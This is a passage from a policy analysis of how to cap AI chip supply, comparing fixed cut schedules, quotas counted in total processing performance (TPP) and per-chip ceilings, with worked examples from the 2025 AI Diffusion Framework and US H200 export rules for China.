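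### Fishing limits and better boats

Fisheries managers have long faced the problem of limits that loosen as equipment improves. Many restrict the number of boats or days at sea, while crews add sonar, satellite positioning and better nets. Managers call the resulting rise in catching power "effort creep" or "technological creep".

Palomares and Pauly reviewed more than 50 estimates of it in 2019. The University of British Columbia, where they work, summarises the result as an average gain of 2% a year, enough for ten boats to fish like twenty after 35 years. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, reports that most of the estimates fall between 2% and 4%, and that shorter studies find faster growth. Palomares and Pauly fitted this relationship as:

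yearly creep in % = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

The formula gives about 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for one covering a century. They think this is because researchers often publish short studies to correct for an effective new device. According to Hoyle, the low figures may be unreliable too, because long studies tend to miss the equipment owners add to existing boats and the knowledge crews gain over time.

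The Pacific tuna fishery shows how managers can deal with creep. Under the Vessel Day Scheme, a group of island states sets a total number of fishing days each year and sells them to fleets. The scheme's rules require a yearly briefing on creep, and *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) notes that managers may need to cut the number of days to compensate. The paper finds no clear rise since 2008 in catches per day or per set of the net. Catches per set around floating objects rose from 1990 to about 2007, as crews adopted drifting rafts that attract fish and carry tracking buoys.

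That stability might be misleading, because better technology could be hiding a decline in the number of fish. The count of fishing days was also unreliable. Crews increasingly logged days spent searching for fish as travel, so the analysts switched to satellite tracking data. An earlier stock assessment suggested that a fishing day was becoming about 2% more effective each year, but the 2025 assessment shows no such trend in the island states' waters.

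Chip performance is easier to measure than a fishing fleet's catching power, and it grows many times faster. Fisheries managers can overlook growth of 2% a year for several years without losing control of the limit, but chip performance doubles in about 18 to 28 months. A chip agreement should therefore require yearly measurements of growth from the start, even if the cuts are fixed.

### The case for and against a schedule

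A fixed schedule lets companies plan. Fabs and data centres take years to build, and their owners would know the quota for each of those years. Inspectors only have to count chips, without testing how fast they are. If the agreement defines a package clearly, disputes about compliance are only about how many packages were made.

A schedule also makes cuts harder to block. Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a reduction in a fixed limit. Cuts already written into the agreement would take effect unless both countries agreed to stop them.

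The main objection to a fixed schedule is that it can't adjust when chips improve faster or slower than expected. Two cuts of 37.5% offset a 2.56-fold gain in performance, but Nvidia's chips improved 3.5-fold from the B200 to Rubin in about two years. A quota filled with B200s and then Rubin chips would have ended up 37% above its target. During the two-year standstill before the B200, the same two cuts would have left a quota of H100s with only 39% of its intended performance.

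Large cuts are also hard to defend in public. In the high case, the quota falls by 90% in five years while the computing power it allows stays the same, and opponents would quote the 90%. Their argument would be strongest when chips had stopped improving for a while, because only then would the cuts reduce the computing power that companies could buy. If governments relaxed the schedule then, the looser quota would still be in force when the next generation of chips arrived.

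## Writing the quota in processing performance

A quota written in TPP doesn't require a forecast of how fast chips will improve, because each faster chip uses up more of it. The United States put such quotas in its export rules in January 2025 but never enforced them. The published rule still shows in detail how the accounting could work and where drafters can go wrong.

### Keeping the account

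The parties first set a total, Q, for the period. An agreed body, here called the registry, then gives every chip model a certified TPP, p. When a manufacturer ships n chips of a model, the registry deducts n × p from the balance, and it approves no shipment that the balance can't cover. Over the whole period:

Σ (n × p) ≤ Q

The sum runs over all models. In the example, a quota of one million H100s becomes a total of 15.8 billion TPP. One year's account might look like this:

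| Shipment | Chips | TPP per chip | Deduction (millions of TPP) | Balance (millions of TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | – | – | – | 15,800 |
| H100 | 200,000 | 15,800 | 3,160 | 12,640 |
| B200 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 6,640 |
| Rubin | 40,000 | 140,000 | 5,600 | 1,040 |
| B300 | 10,000 | 56,000 | 560 | 480 |

If the manufacturer then applies to ship 5,000 more Rubin chips, which total 700 million TPP, the registry can approve only 3,428 of them. About 403,000 chips will then have used up a quota that would have covered a million H100s.

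The number of chips allowed is Q ÷ P, where P is the average TPP of the chips shipped. If P grows by a factor of g in a year, the number allowed falls by the same factor, which is the cut a perfectly forecast schedule would have made. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, so switching from the B200 to Rubin lowers the number of chips allowed by 71% and leaves total performance unchanged. During Nvidia's two-year standstill before the B200, the number would have stayed level.

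The drawback of a performance quota is that inspectors have to identify each chip as well as count it. Recording a Rubin chip as a B200 would leave 100,000 TPP uncounted, more than six H100s' worth. The registry also needs a separate certificate for each version of a chip, because versions can have different ratings. The B200's rating, for example, depends on whether Nvidia sells it singly or in a server rack. Manufacturers' data sheets could supply the ratings, and laboratory tests could check them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a precedent in January with its rule on chip sales to China, which requires independent testing in the United States to verify a chip's specifications.

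Unlike a unit cap, an indexed quota also lets companies save unused quota without a conversion rule, because a million TPP saved in year 1 is still a million TPP in year 6. It doesn't favour powerful chips over weak ones either. In the earlier price comparison, a $20,000 slot made the B200 a cheaper source of computing power than Google's TPU v6e. If quota instead costs $8,000 per H100-equivalent, the totals are $12,600 for the TPU and $22,600 for the B200, so the TPU keeps its advantage. Manufacturers also gain nothing by putting more dies into a package, since the TPP rises with them. They would still have a reason to improve features of the chip that TPP doesn't measure.

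### The 2025 allocations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained shut out. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, received the same allocation, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The bureau would normally approve export licences until a country reached that total, and refuse them afterwards.

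The bureau could raise a country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave the United States suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. The list of such countries was empty when the rule was published. A separate exception for low processing performance let each recipient outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence.

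The table converts these limits, and the example's quota, into numbers of chips.

| Chip | TPP | Example quota (15.8 billion TPP) | Country allocation (790 million TPP) | Yearly exception (26.9 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,000,000 | 49,900 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 395,000 | 19,750 | 670 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 282,000 | 14,100 | 480 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 113,000 | 5,640 | 190 |

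The H100 figures for the two US limits use the chip's unrounded TPP of 15,832. A doubled allocation would cover about 99,800 H100s or 11,300 Rubin chips. The B300 row uses that chip's 4-bit speed. If the rule had counted only 8-bit speed, a country could have bought as many B300s as B200s.

### What the bureau counted, and when

The country allocation was a cap on stock because it limited the *installed base*. Chips that a country had received before 2025 didn't count, nor did chips that had since failed, been lost or damaged, or left through resale or relocation. An owner could therefore replace retired chips, but only with chips of the same total performance. Installing one Rubin chip would have required retiring about nine H100s. This gives a clear meaning to the "replacement of aging chips" in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

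Such credits also give owners a reason to report working chips as broken. Companies with a special authorisation, described below, would have had to report their chips to the bureau twice a year, facility by facility, including losses, failures and resales. A treaty could go further and require serial numbers and proof of destruction before any quota is restored. The registry should credit a seller for resold chips only when it counts them against the buyer's quota.

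The bureau planned to deduct TPP when it granted a licence, before the chips left the factory. Exporters could have tied up an allocation by applying for chips that nobody had ordered, so the rule required a purchase order or similar contract with each application. It also shortened the usual licence term from four years to one. A production quota could avoid the problem by deducting each chip's TPP when the chip passes its final test.

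The bureau said it would count exports from 13 January 2025, when the rule took effect, to discourage a rush of early orders, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* instead gives the starting date for the count as 1 January. The page was to carry a table of each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far, so that exporters could see how much remained.

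The rule contains a more serious inconsistency about the counting period. According to one passage in its introduction, the bureau would total the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". Under the regulation itself, the bureau would keep a running total from 2025. The regulation is binding, and another passage of the introduction is consistent with it. If the count had restarted each year, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP over the three years, three times the intended amount.

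### Computing power outside the country total

A country could acquire far more than 790 million TPP, because several kinds of import didn't count towards its allocation. Under the exception for small purchases, thirty recipients that each bought the maximum would have brought in 807 million TPP in one year. To stop companies from multiplying their allowance through subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* defines the recipient as the ultimate parent that owns the chips. Each buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and notify the bureau on reaching it. Exporters had to give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 200 H100s or 23 Rubin chips.

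Large data-centre companies could apply for "validated end user" status by meeting strict security conditions. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could then build in most of the world, but they could put no more than 25% of their total TPP outside those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their TPP at home. Because these limits were percentages, each company's allowance grew with its total TPP.

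A company from elsewhere could become a "national" validated end user, with its own limit in each country where the bureau approved it. That limit rose by quarter:

| Period | Limit per company and country (millions of TPP) | In H100s | In Nvidia's newest chip at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 15,800 (B200) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 28,300 (B300) |
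| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 33,900 (B300) |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 30,500 (Rubin) |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 36,200 (Rubin) |

The limit grew by 316.5 million TPP a quarter until early 2026 and then by 791.25 million a quarter. At 15,825 TPP per H100, these steps are exactly 20,000 and 50,000 chips, so the bureau appears to have planned in H100s and converted to TPP. Like the country allocation, each quarter's limit applies to total installed chips, so a company couldn't add the limits together.

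Several validated companies could operate in one country, and their chips didn't count towards the country's allocation. A country with two of them in 2027 could have held 10.9 billion TPP, nearly fourteen times its allocation, not counting purchases by smaller buyers. The bureau deliberately allowed this because it wanted computing power to go to companies that accepted its security conditions. A treaty meant to limit total computing power would have to count every chip against some allocation.

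### How the totals could change

The framework has no formula for adjusting its quotas. The bureau set allocations for three years, through 2027, to give companies some predictability. It set none beyond that, citing changes in national security, geopolitics and the AI industry. Each year, it was to review allocations for later years with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

The text does not specify what would have happened on 1 January 2028 if a review had run late. According to the introduction, the licensing policies would continue unless the bureau changed the regulation, but the allocation covers only 2025 to 2027. Cautious officials might have treated an exhausted quota as still exhausted, while exporters could have argued that the quota had lapsed. A treaty should specify the total that applies if the parties fail to agree on a new one.

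The bureau could easily have changed the numbers, because US export-control law exempts it from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments first. Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an attempt to change the numbers could end in deadlock, but an indexed quota would at least not loosen as chips improved in the meantime.

### The objection that the quota buys fewer chips

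Critics saw the falling number of chips as a defect. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calculates that an allocation worth 50,000 H100s covers only 21,988 B200s or 13,193 GB300s, the rack version of the B300. (These numbers imply a TPP of 36,000 for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300, slightly different from the values used here.) Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, it estimates that the same allocation would cover about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. CSIS concludes that caps that look generous soon restrict the computing power available to the countries concerned.

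The arithmetic is sound, and Rubin brought the number below 6,400 a year early. But the conclusion rests on confusing the number of chips with computing power. By the agreed measure, 5,640 Rubin chips provide as much computing power as 49,900 H100s. An index is meant to keep each country's computing power from growing almost ninefold when it switches from H100s to Rubin chips.

The framework restricted exports of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 49,900 H100s would take about 23 days to perform that many operations. Newer chips with the same total TPP would take about as long, insofar as TPP reflects real speed, so the quota allowed as many training runs of this size in 2027 as in 2025.

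The stronger part of the objection is that a country with constant computing power falls further behind leading developers each year, because they keep building larger clusters. In early 2025, a country's allocation was 25% larger than the limit for one national validated end user, but by 2027 it would have been only 16% of that limit. CSIS warns that governments won't accept being held a generation behind, and expects some to look for alternatives outside American control.

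### Holding still or keeping pace

Whether that is a fault depends on the quota's purpose. A treaty to restrain the growth of AI needs to keep total performance level, but an export rule meant to keep other countries a fixed distance behind the leaders needs quotas that grow with the leaders' clusters.

If the parties raise a performance quota by a factor of k each year, the number of chips it allows changes by a factor of k ÷ g. With k at 1, the total performance allowed stays constant and the number of chips falls. With k equal to g, the number of chips stays constant, and the quota loosens exactly as a unit cap does. Parties who responded to CSIS's complaint in this way would have to certify every chip and would still get the erosion they wanted to prevent. To keep a constant share of world capacity, k would have to match the growth of that capacity, recently a factor of about 2.5 a year.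 After two years, an allocation of 790 million TPP would still be 790 million with k at 1, about 2.0 billion with k equal to g (taking g as 1.6), and 4.9 billion with k at 2.5.

The bureau chose limits that would rise over time for its national validated end users. It estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need in each of the next three years and set the limits about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind those estimates. The limits rose eightfold from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2027, or 2.8-fold a year.

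Like a schedule of cuts, these limits depended on a forecast, in this case of cluster size. Had the leading clusters grown only 1.6-fold a year, the limits would have caught up with them in less than two years. Faster growth would have widened the gap. The limit was also flat throughout 2027, so companies would have fallen further behind that year whatever the forecast. Measuring a quota in TPP protects it only from errors about how fast each chip improves.

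### How the framework ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security, by then under the Trump administration, announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most companies had to comply. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons concerns using TPP as the unit.

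The regulation remained law for another eighteen months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau declined to enforce it, while older licence requirements for countries such as China still applied. A new rule on remote access to advanced chips formally ended the regulation when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with narrower controls and removed both the exception for small purchases and the data-centre authorisation for validated end users.

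The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as stating that the framework "has never been enforced". The framework therefore gives no evidence of how TPP quotas work in practice. No country had to stop importing on reaching its total, and no one learned whether buyers would split their orders, exaggerate their losses or dispute a chip's rating. The framework does show that a government with long experience of export controls considered the accounting workable, and that lawyers could write it into a regulation.

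An early draft of a replacement may have gone back to counting chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300s and special terms for clusters of 200,000 or more. If the draft applied those numbers to any chip, the lower limit would have risen from 56 million to 140 million TPP as buyers moved from GB300s to Rubin. But a journalist or official could equally have converted limits written in TPP into chip counts. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

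### TPP in the current licence rules

Regulators still use TPP to measure total computing power. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the bureau counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings.

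The threshold equals about 760 H100s, 300 B200s or 86 Rubin chips, so it covers smaller groups of chips as chips improve. It triggers a licence requirement but does not set a total for a country or the world. Still, data-centre operators now have to know how much TPP they provide to each group of customers, which is most of the record-keeping an indexed quota would need.

The framework also began requiring exporters to state the combined TPP of the chips in each item on a licence application and to attach the purchase order. Both requirements were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation that still included instructions for country allocations the bureau no longer applied. The framework's formal rescission in November may have ended both requirements.

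Even before the framework, exporters had to notify the bureau and state each chip's TPP before selling certain less powerful chips to China and other embargoed countries. That duty is more likely to survive because it predates the framework, which added a question about the total TPP of any cluster the chips would join. Under the new rule, American companies that receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil don't need a licence but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If those reports list the model and number of chips, the bureau can calculate the TPP itself.

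## Combining a count with a performance ceiling or a moving reference

A drafter who doesn't want to track TPP can cap the number of chips instead and add a second rule to limit how much that cap loosens as chips improve. Since 2025, US officials and legislators have adopted or proposed several such rules for chip sales to China. The second rule can set a maximum performance per chip, tie exports to US sales, or follow the performance of China's own chips.

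### A ceiling on each chip

Before 2026, the US government normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also the same, about 15,800. The MI325X has the same peak speed as AMD's earlier MI300X, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, just under the ceiling.

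The rule itself doesn't fix a number of chips, but a quota could combine a count with this ceiling. The most such a quota can ever admit is the number of chips times the ceiling, so its total loosening can't exceed:

maximum loosening = TPP ceiling ÷ average TPP at the start

For a quota that starts with H200s, this is 21,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1.33. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 to 1.6 a year, the average reaches the ceiling within about 7 to 11 months and then stops rising. In the example of one million chips a year, the quota would admit at most 1.33 million H100-equivalents in the fifth year, compared with 3.3 to 6.6 million without a ceiling. The five-year total would be about 6.3 million instead of 10.0 to 15.8 million.

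The ceiling limits loosening less if the quota is based on slower chips. The average chip sold in the third quarter of 2024 had 0.6 times the H100's performance, and a quota based on that average could loosen by a factor of 2.2. A drafter can avoid this by dividing the intended total performance by the ceiling instead of by the current average. For the example's 15.8 billion TPP, that gives a quota of 752,000 chips, whose combined performance can't exceed the total whatever mix of models manufacturers sell.

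Inspectors have less to check under a count with a performance ceiling than under an indexed quota. They don't need a chip's exact rating, only confirmation that it is below the ceiling, which the bureau gets from independent laboratories. But buyers lose access to the fastest chips. An indexed quota of 15.8 billion TPP would allow them 113,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, while a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip would allow none. Manufacturers could use newer processes to make small, efficient chips just under the ceiling, but data centres would have to connect many more of them.

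A ceiling without a count doesn't limit total performance. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called this danger "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" in a committee letter (2025).

### The reported cap of 75,000 chips

Officials discussed adding a count to the ceiling. *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* (Hawkins and King, Bloomberg, March 2026) reported that each Chinese company might be able to buy up to 75,000 H200s, with any MI325Xs counting toward the same number. An earlier limit of one million chips for China as a whole would also have applied. Fourteen customers buying the maximum could have used up that total, but most applications came from a few large companies.

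The table shows what 75,000 of each chip amounts to.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Total for 75,000 (billions of TPP) | Compared with H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| Any chip at the ceiling | 21,000 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 10.5 | 8.86 |

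A customer who filled the quota with MI325Xs would therefore get 32% more performance than one who bought only H200s. If the government later raised the ceiling to admit Rubin but kept the count, each customer could receive nearly nine times as much performance as with H200s. That is a real possibility, since the administration considered allowing Blackwell sales before it settled on the H200, which already has about six times the computing power of the chips the administration had previously authorised.

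Some officials considered the number of chips the most important constraint. According to Hawkins and King, 75,000 chips would be enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts, while a million in one cluster would make one of the world's largest supercomputers. Nvidia complained that the conditions on H200 sales were so burdensome that they could deter customers. The cap was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted.

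Licensing records suggest that officials used the number 75,000, but not as a combined limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of these normally confidential records in November 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, finds requests for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, of which the bureau approved 879,868. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD received approval to sell about the same number to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

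With 75,000 chips from each supplier, ByteDance could have acquired 2.75 billion TPP, the equivalent of 174,000 H100s. A combined cap would have limited it to the equivalent of between 75,000 and 99,000 H100s. A per-customer cap therefore has to specify whether purchases from different suppliers and by different subsidiaries count together.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had testified that only a very small quantity had reached China. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The allowance it gives, up to 100,000 chips per company, doesn't match the licensing records. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China*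 (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China at $2.4 billion in one quarter. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s there by November, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The Commerce Department said at the time that it still based its licensing on the January rule.

The main disagreement is about whether China should have such chips at all. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia adds that Chinese companies that depend on its products won't give Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, the revenue and software developers needed to compete abroad. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, argued at a hearing that unrestricted sales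 of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States in AI. After the records came out, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

### Half of American sales

The January rule does contain a limit on volume, but ties it to American purchases. An exporter must show that its sales of a chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of its sales of that chip to customers in the United States for use there. The regulation compares total TPP and counts American sales from the chip's launch until the date of the licence application:

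TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers since launch

When the limit compares sales of a single model, the TPP per chip cancels out, and the exporter may sell one chip to China for every two it sells in America. The bureau's introduction to the rule accordingly describes the limit in terms of products shipped. The unit matters only if an exporter can add different models together. Suppose American customers have bought a million chips of 5,000 TPP and 100,000 chips of 20,000 TPP. With a separate limit for each model, the exporter could sell China 50,000 of the faster chips. If it could combine the models' TPP, it could sell 175,000, and if it could combine the number of chips, 550,000. The regulation applies the ratio to "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests that each model has its own limit. A treaty should state explicitly that the limits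 are separate.

The ratio also discourages chips designed only for China, because a chip with no American customers has an allowance of zero, however far it falls below the ceiling. The rule's summary adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, but the regulation itself doesn't include that condition.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated what the limit would admit. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. Because the H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS assumes that two million of them were H200s. It also assumes that 85% went to American users, based on the US share of supercomputer capacity outside China. The limit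 is then:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

Adding the MI325X, by the same calculation, raises the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If the government also allowed exports of every other chip below the ceilings, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expected only the H200 and MI325X to receive licences, because President Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on them that works as a fee on sales to China.

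These numbers depend heavily on the assumed H200 total. If 1.5 million were sold instead of two million, China's allowance would be about 640,000, and if 2.5 million were sold, it would be 1.06 million. Each change of ten percentage points in the American share of sales changes the allowance by 100,000 chips. CNAS's main comparison, that 890,000 is about twice China's expected domestic production in 2026, is even less secure, because CNAS's production figure of 390,000 H200-equivalents is the average of two forecasts, one more than twice the other.

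CNAS's figures imply that American customers had bought about 62,000 MI325Xs, which would allow about 31,000 to go to China. But AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi add up to about 225,000, seven times as many. CNAS may have underestimated AMD's American sales or, because the limit applies to exports and not to approvals, AMD may have obtained licences that it couldn't fully use. Nvidia's approvals, at most 655,000 chips, were well within CNAS's estimate for the H200.

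The limit stops growing when its reference does. American customers had largely moved to Blackwell by 2025, so H200 sales in the United States had levelled off, and CNAS didn't expect China's allowance to rise much further. It notes that the American lead would widen if US computing capacity kept tripling each year. But each newly permitted model would bring a new allowance. Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Assuming the same American share, half of US purchases would be almost 1.3 million chips, or 3.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times the H200 allowance.

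The ratio needs no forecast and keeps exports of each model below American purchases, but CNAS objects that the government can change the rule or approve exports above the limit whenever it chooses. CNAS also doubts that exporters can honestly certify that Chinese orders won't reduce supply to American customers, because the H200 needs the same scarce manufacturing and packaging capacity as Blackwell.

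The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory makers can't increase the supply of HBM3e, the high-bandwidth memory that both chips use. Together, those B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. This objection applies to new production, so it has less force for the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025, whose memory could no longer go into a B200.

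### A threshold that follows China's best chip

Moolenaar's August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a *rolling technical threshold*, under which American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best one it could produce in commercially useful quantities. He objected to rules that set the limit relative to American technology, such as allowing China to buy the fourth-best American chip. The bureau would set the threshold using TPP, performance density (TPP divided by die area), interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and would base the level on a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies.

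The letter doesn't define "marginal", and which chips qualify depends on the definition. CNAS's production figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Moolenaar calls China's leading AI chip, has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP, or roughly 12,000. A 10% margin over the 910C would set the threshold at 13,200 and exclude the H200, while a margin of a third would set it at about 16,000 and allow the H200 on TPP, though it might still fail on another measure.

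The threshold would also rise with Chinese technology. If China's best chip improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, a limit of 13,200 TPP would become 19,800 after one year and 29,700 after two. A quota with a fixed number of chips would loosen at the same rate, whereas the January rule's ceiling would stay at 21,000 TPP.

Moolenaar argues that slightly better American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving them much that they couldn't get at home. Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to a government projection he cites, so its customers would still need imports. Later events cast some doubt on whether China would buy such chips. Beijing rejected Nvidia's H20, and in early 2026 Chinese officials told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary, although it is much faster and would be harder to refuse than a chip barely better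 than Huawei's.

Companies would also struggle to plan around a threshold based on secret intelligence, because they couldn't reproduce the calculation. And a Chinese manufacturer could raise the threshold by making a modest number of expensive showcase chips, unless the agencies strictly applied the condition about commercial quantities.

### A tenth of a growing total

To prevent large purchases of permitted chips, the letter adds a limit on volume. China's total computing power, including from chips it makes itself, should stay at or below 10% of the American total. Because the limit is a share of the American total, it grows at the same rate as that total. The table gives all figures in millions and assumes an American total of ten million H100-equivalents in year 1.

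| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US total grows 2.5-fold a year** | | | | | |
| US total | 10 | 25 | 63 | 156 | 391 |
| China's limit at 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 39.1 |
| **US total grows 1.6-fold a year** | | | | | |
| US total | 10 | 16 | 26 | 41 | 66 |
| China's limit at 10% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

If the American total grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent trend, China's limit would match the initial American total after two and a half years. The absolute gap between the two countries would widen from 9 million to 352 million H100-equivalents, which fits Moolenaar's stated aim of an ever-widening gap. But if the worry is what China could do with a given amount of computing power, the limit would only delay China in reaching that amount. A treaty that used such a ratio to restrain AI in general would also need a cap on the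 reference country, since every chip added there raises the other country's limit.

The United States could enforce the 10% limit only through its own exports. Permitted imports would equal the limit minus China's existing stock and new domestic production. If those two alone exceeded 10%, China would be over the limit even if the United States refused every licence.

China may already have been over the limit when Moolenaar wrote. In the supercomputer data that CNAS uses, the United States had 74.4% of world capacity in early 2025, and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5%. That leaves 14.1% for China, or 19% of the American total. The data cover only some of the world's computing power, but if they are roughly representative, the limit would have allowed no sales until the American total had almost doubled.

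The government has adopted neither the rolling threshold nor the 10% share. Moolenaar also wanted to apply the chip threshold to remote access through American cloud companies, and he welcomed the separate remote-access restrictions that the bureau issued in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China.

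### Thresholds counted in GB300s

The draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 reportedly set its licensing thresholds as counts of a specific chip, Nvidia's GB300. EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that, above the lowest tier of 1,000 chips, foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 would have needed government-to-government assurances. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

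An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the lowest tier as fewer than 1,000 GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". If the draft contained those words, it used the GB300 as a unit of performance, like the H100-equivalent, and the thresholds would not have loosened when Rubin arrived. The draft would still have needed to define "equivalent", because the result depends on the measure used. At the GB300's TPP of 56,000, the three thresholds correspond to about 3,500, 354,000 and 709,000 H100s, but by 8-bit speed alone they correspond to 2,530, 253,000 and 506,000.

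Thresholds counted in units of a familiar chip are easy for buyers to understand, and tiers based on size let officials concentrate on large clusters while small customers wait less. The draft's reach was more controversial. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) notes that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

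The department withdrew the draft about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for review. An official told Reuters that it was only ever a draft and that all discussions of it were preliminary.

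## What a performance measure leaves out

A constant TPP total doesn't guarantee a constant amount of useful computing power. The example's 15.8 billion TPP would cover one million of Nvidia's H100s or 6.7 million of its H20s, and for some tasks the H20s would do eight times as much work. TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed in its best number format, not its memory, the links between chips or the software that runs on them.

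### Earlier changes of measure

For more than a decade, US export controls on computers used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which included operations on short numbers. Ordinary PC processors then gained multimedia circuits that performed many of these operations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) concluded that counting these operations overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

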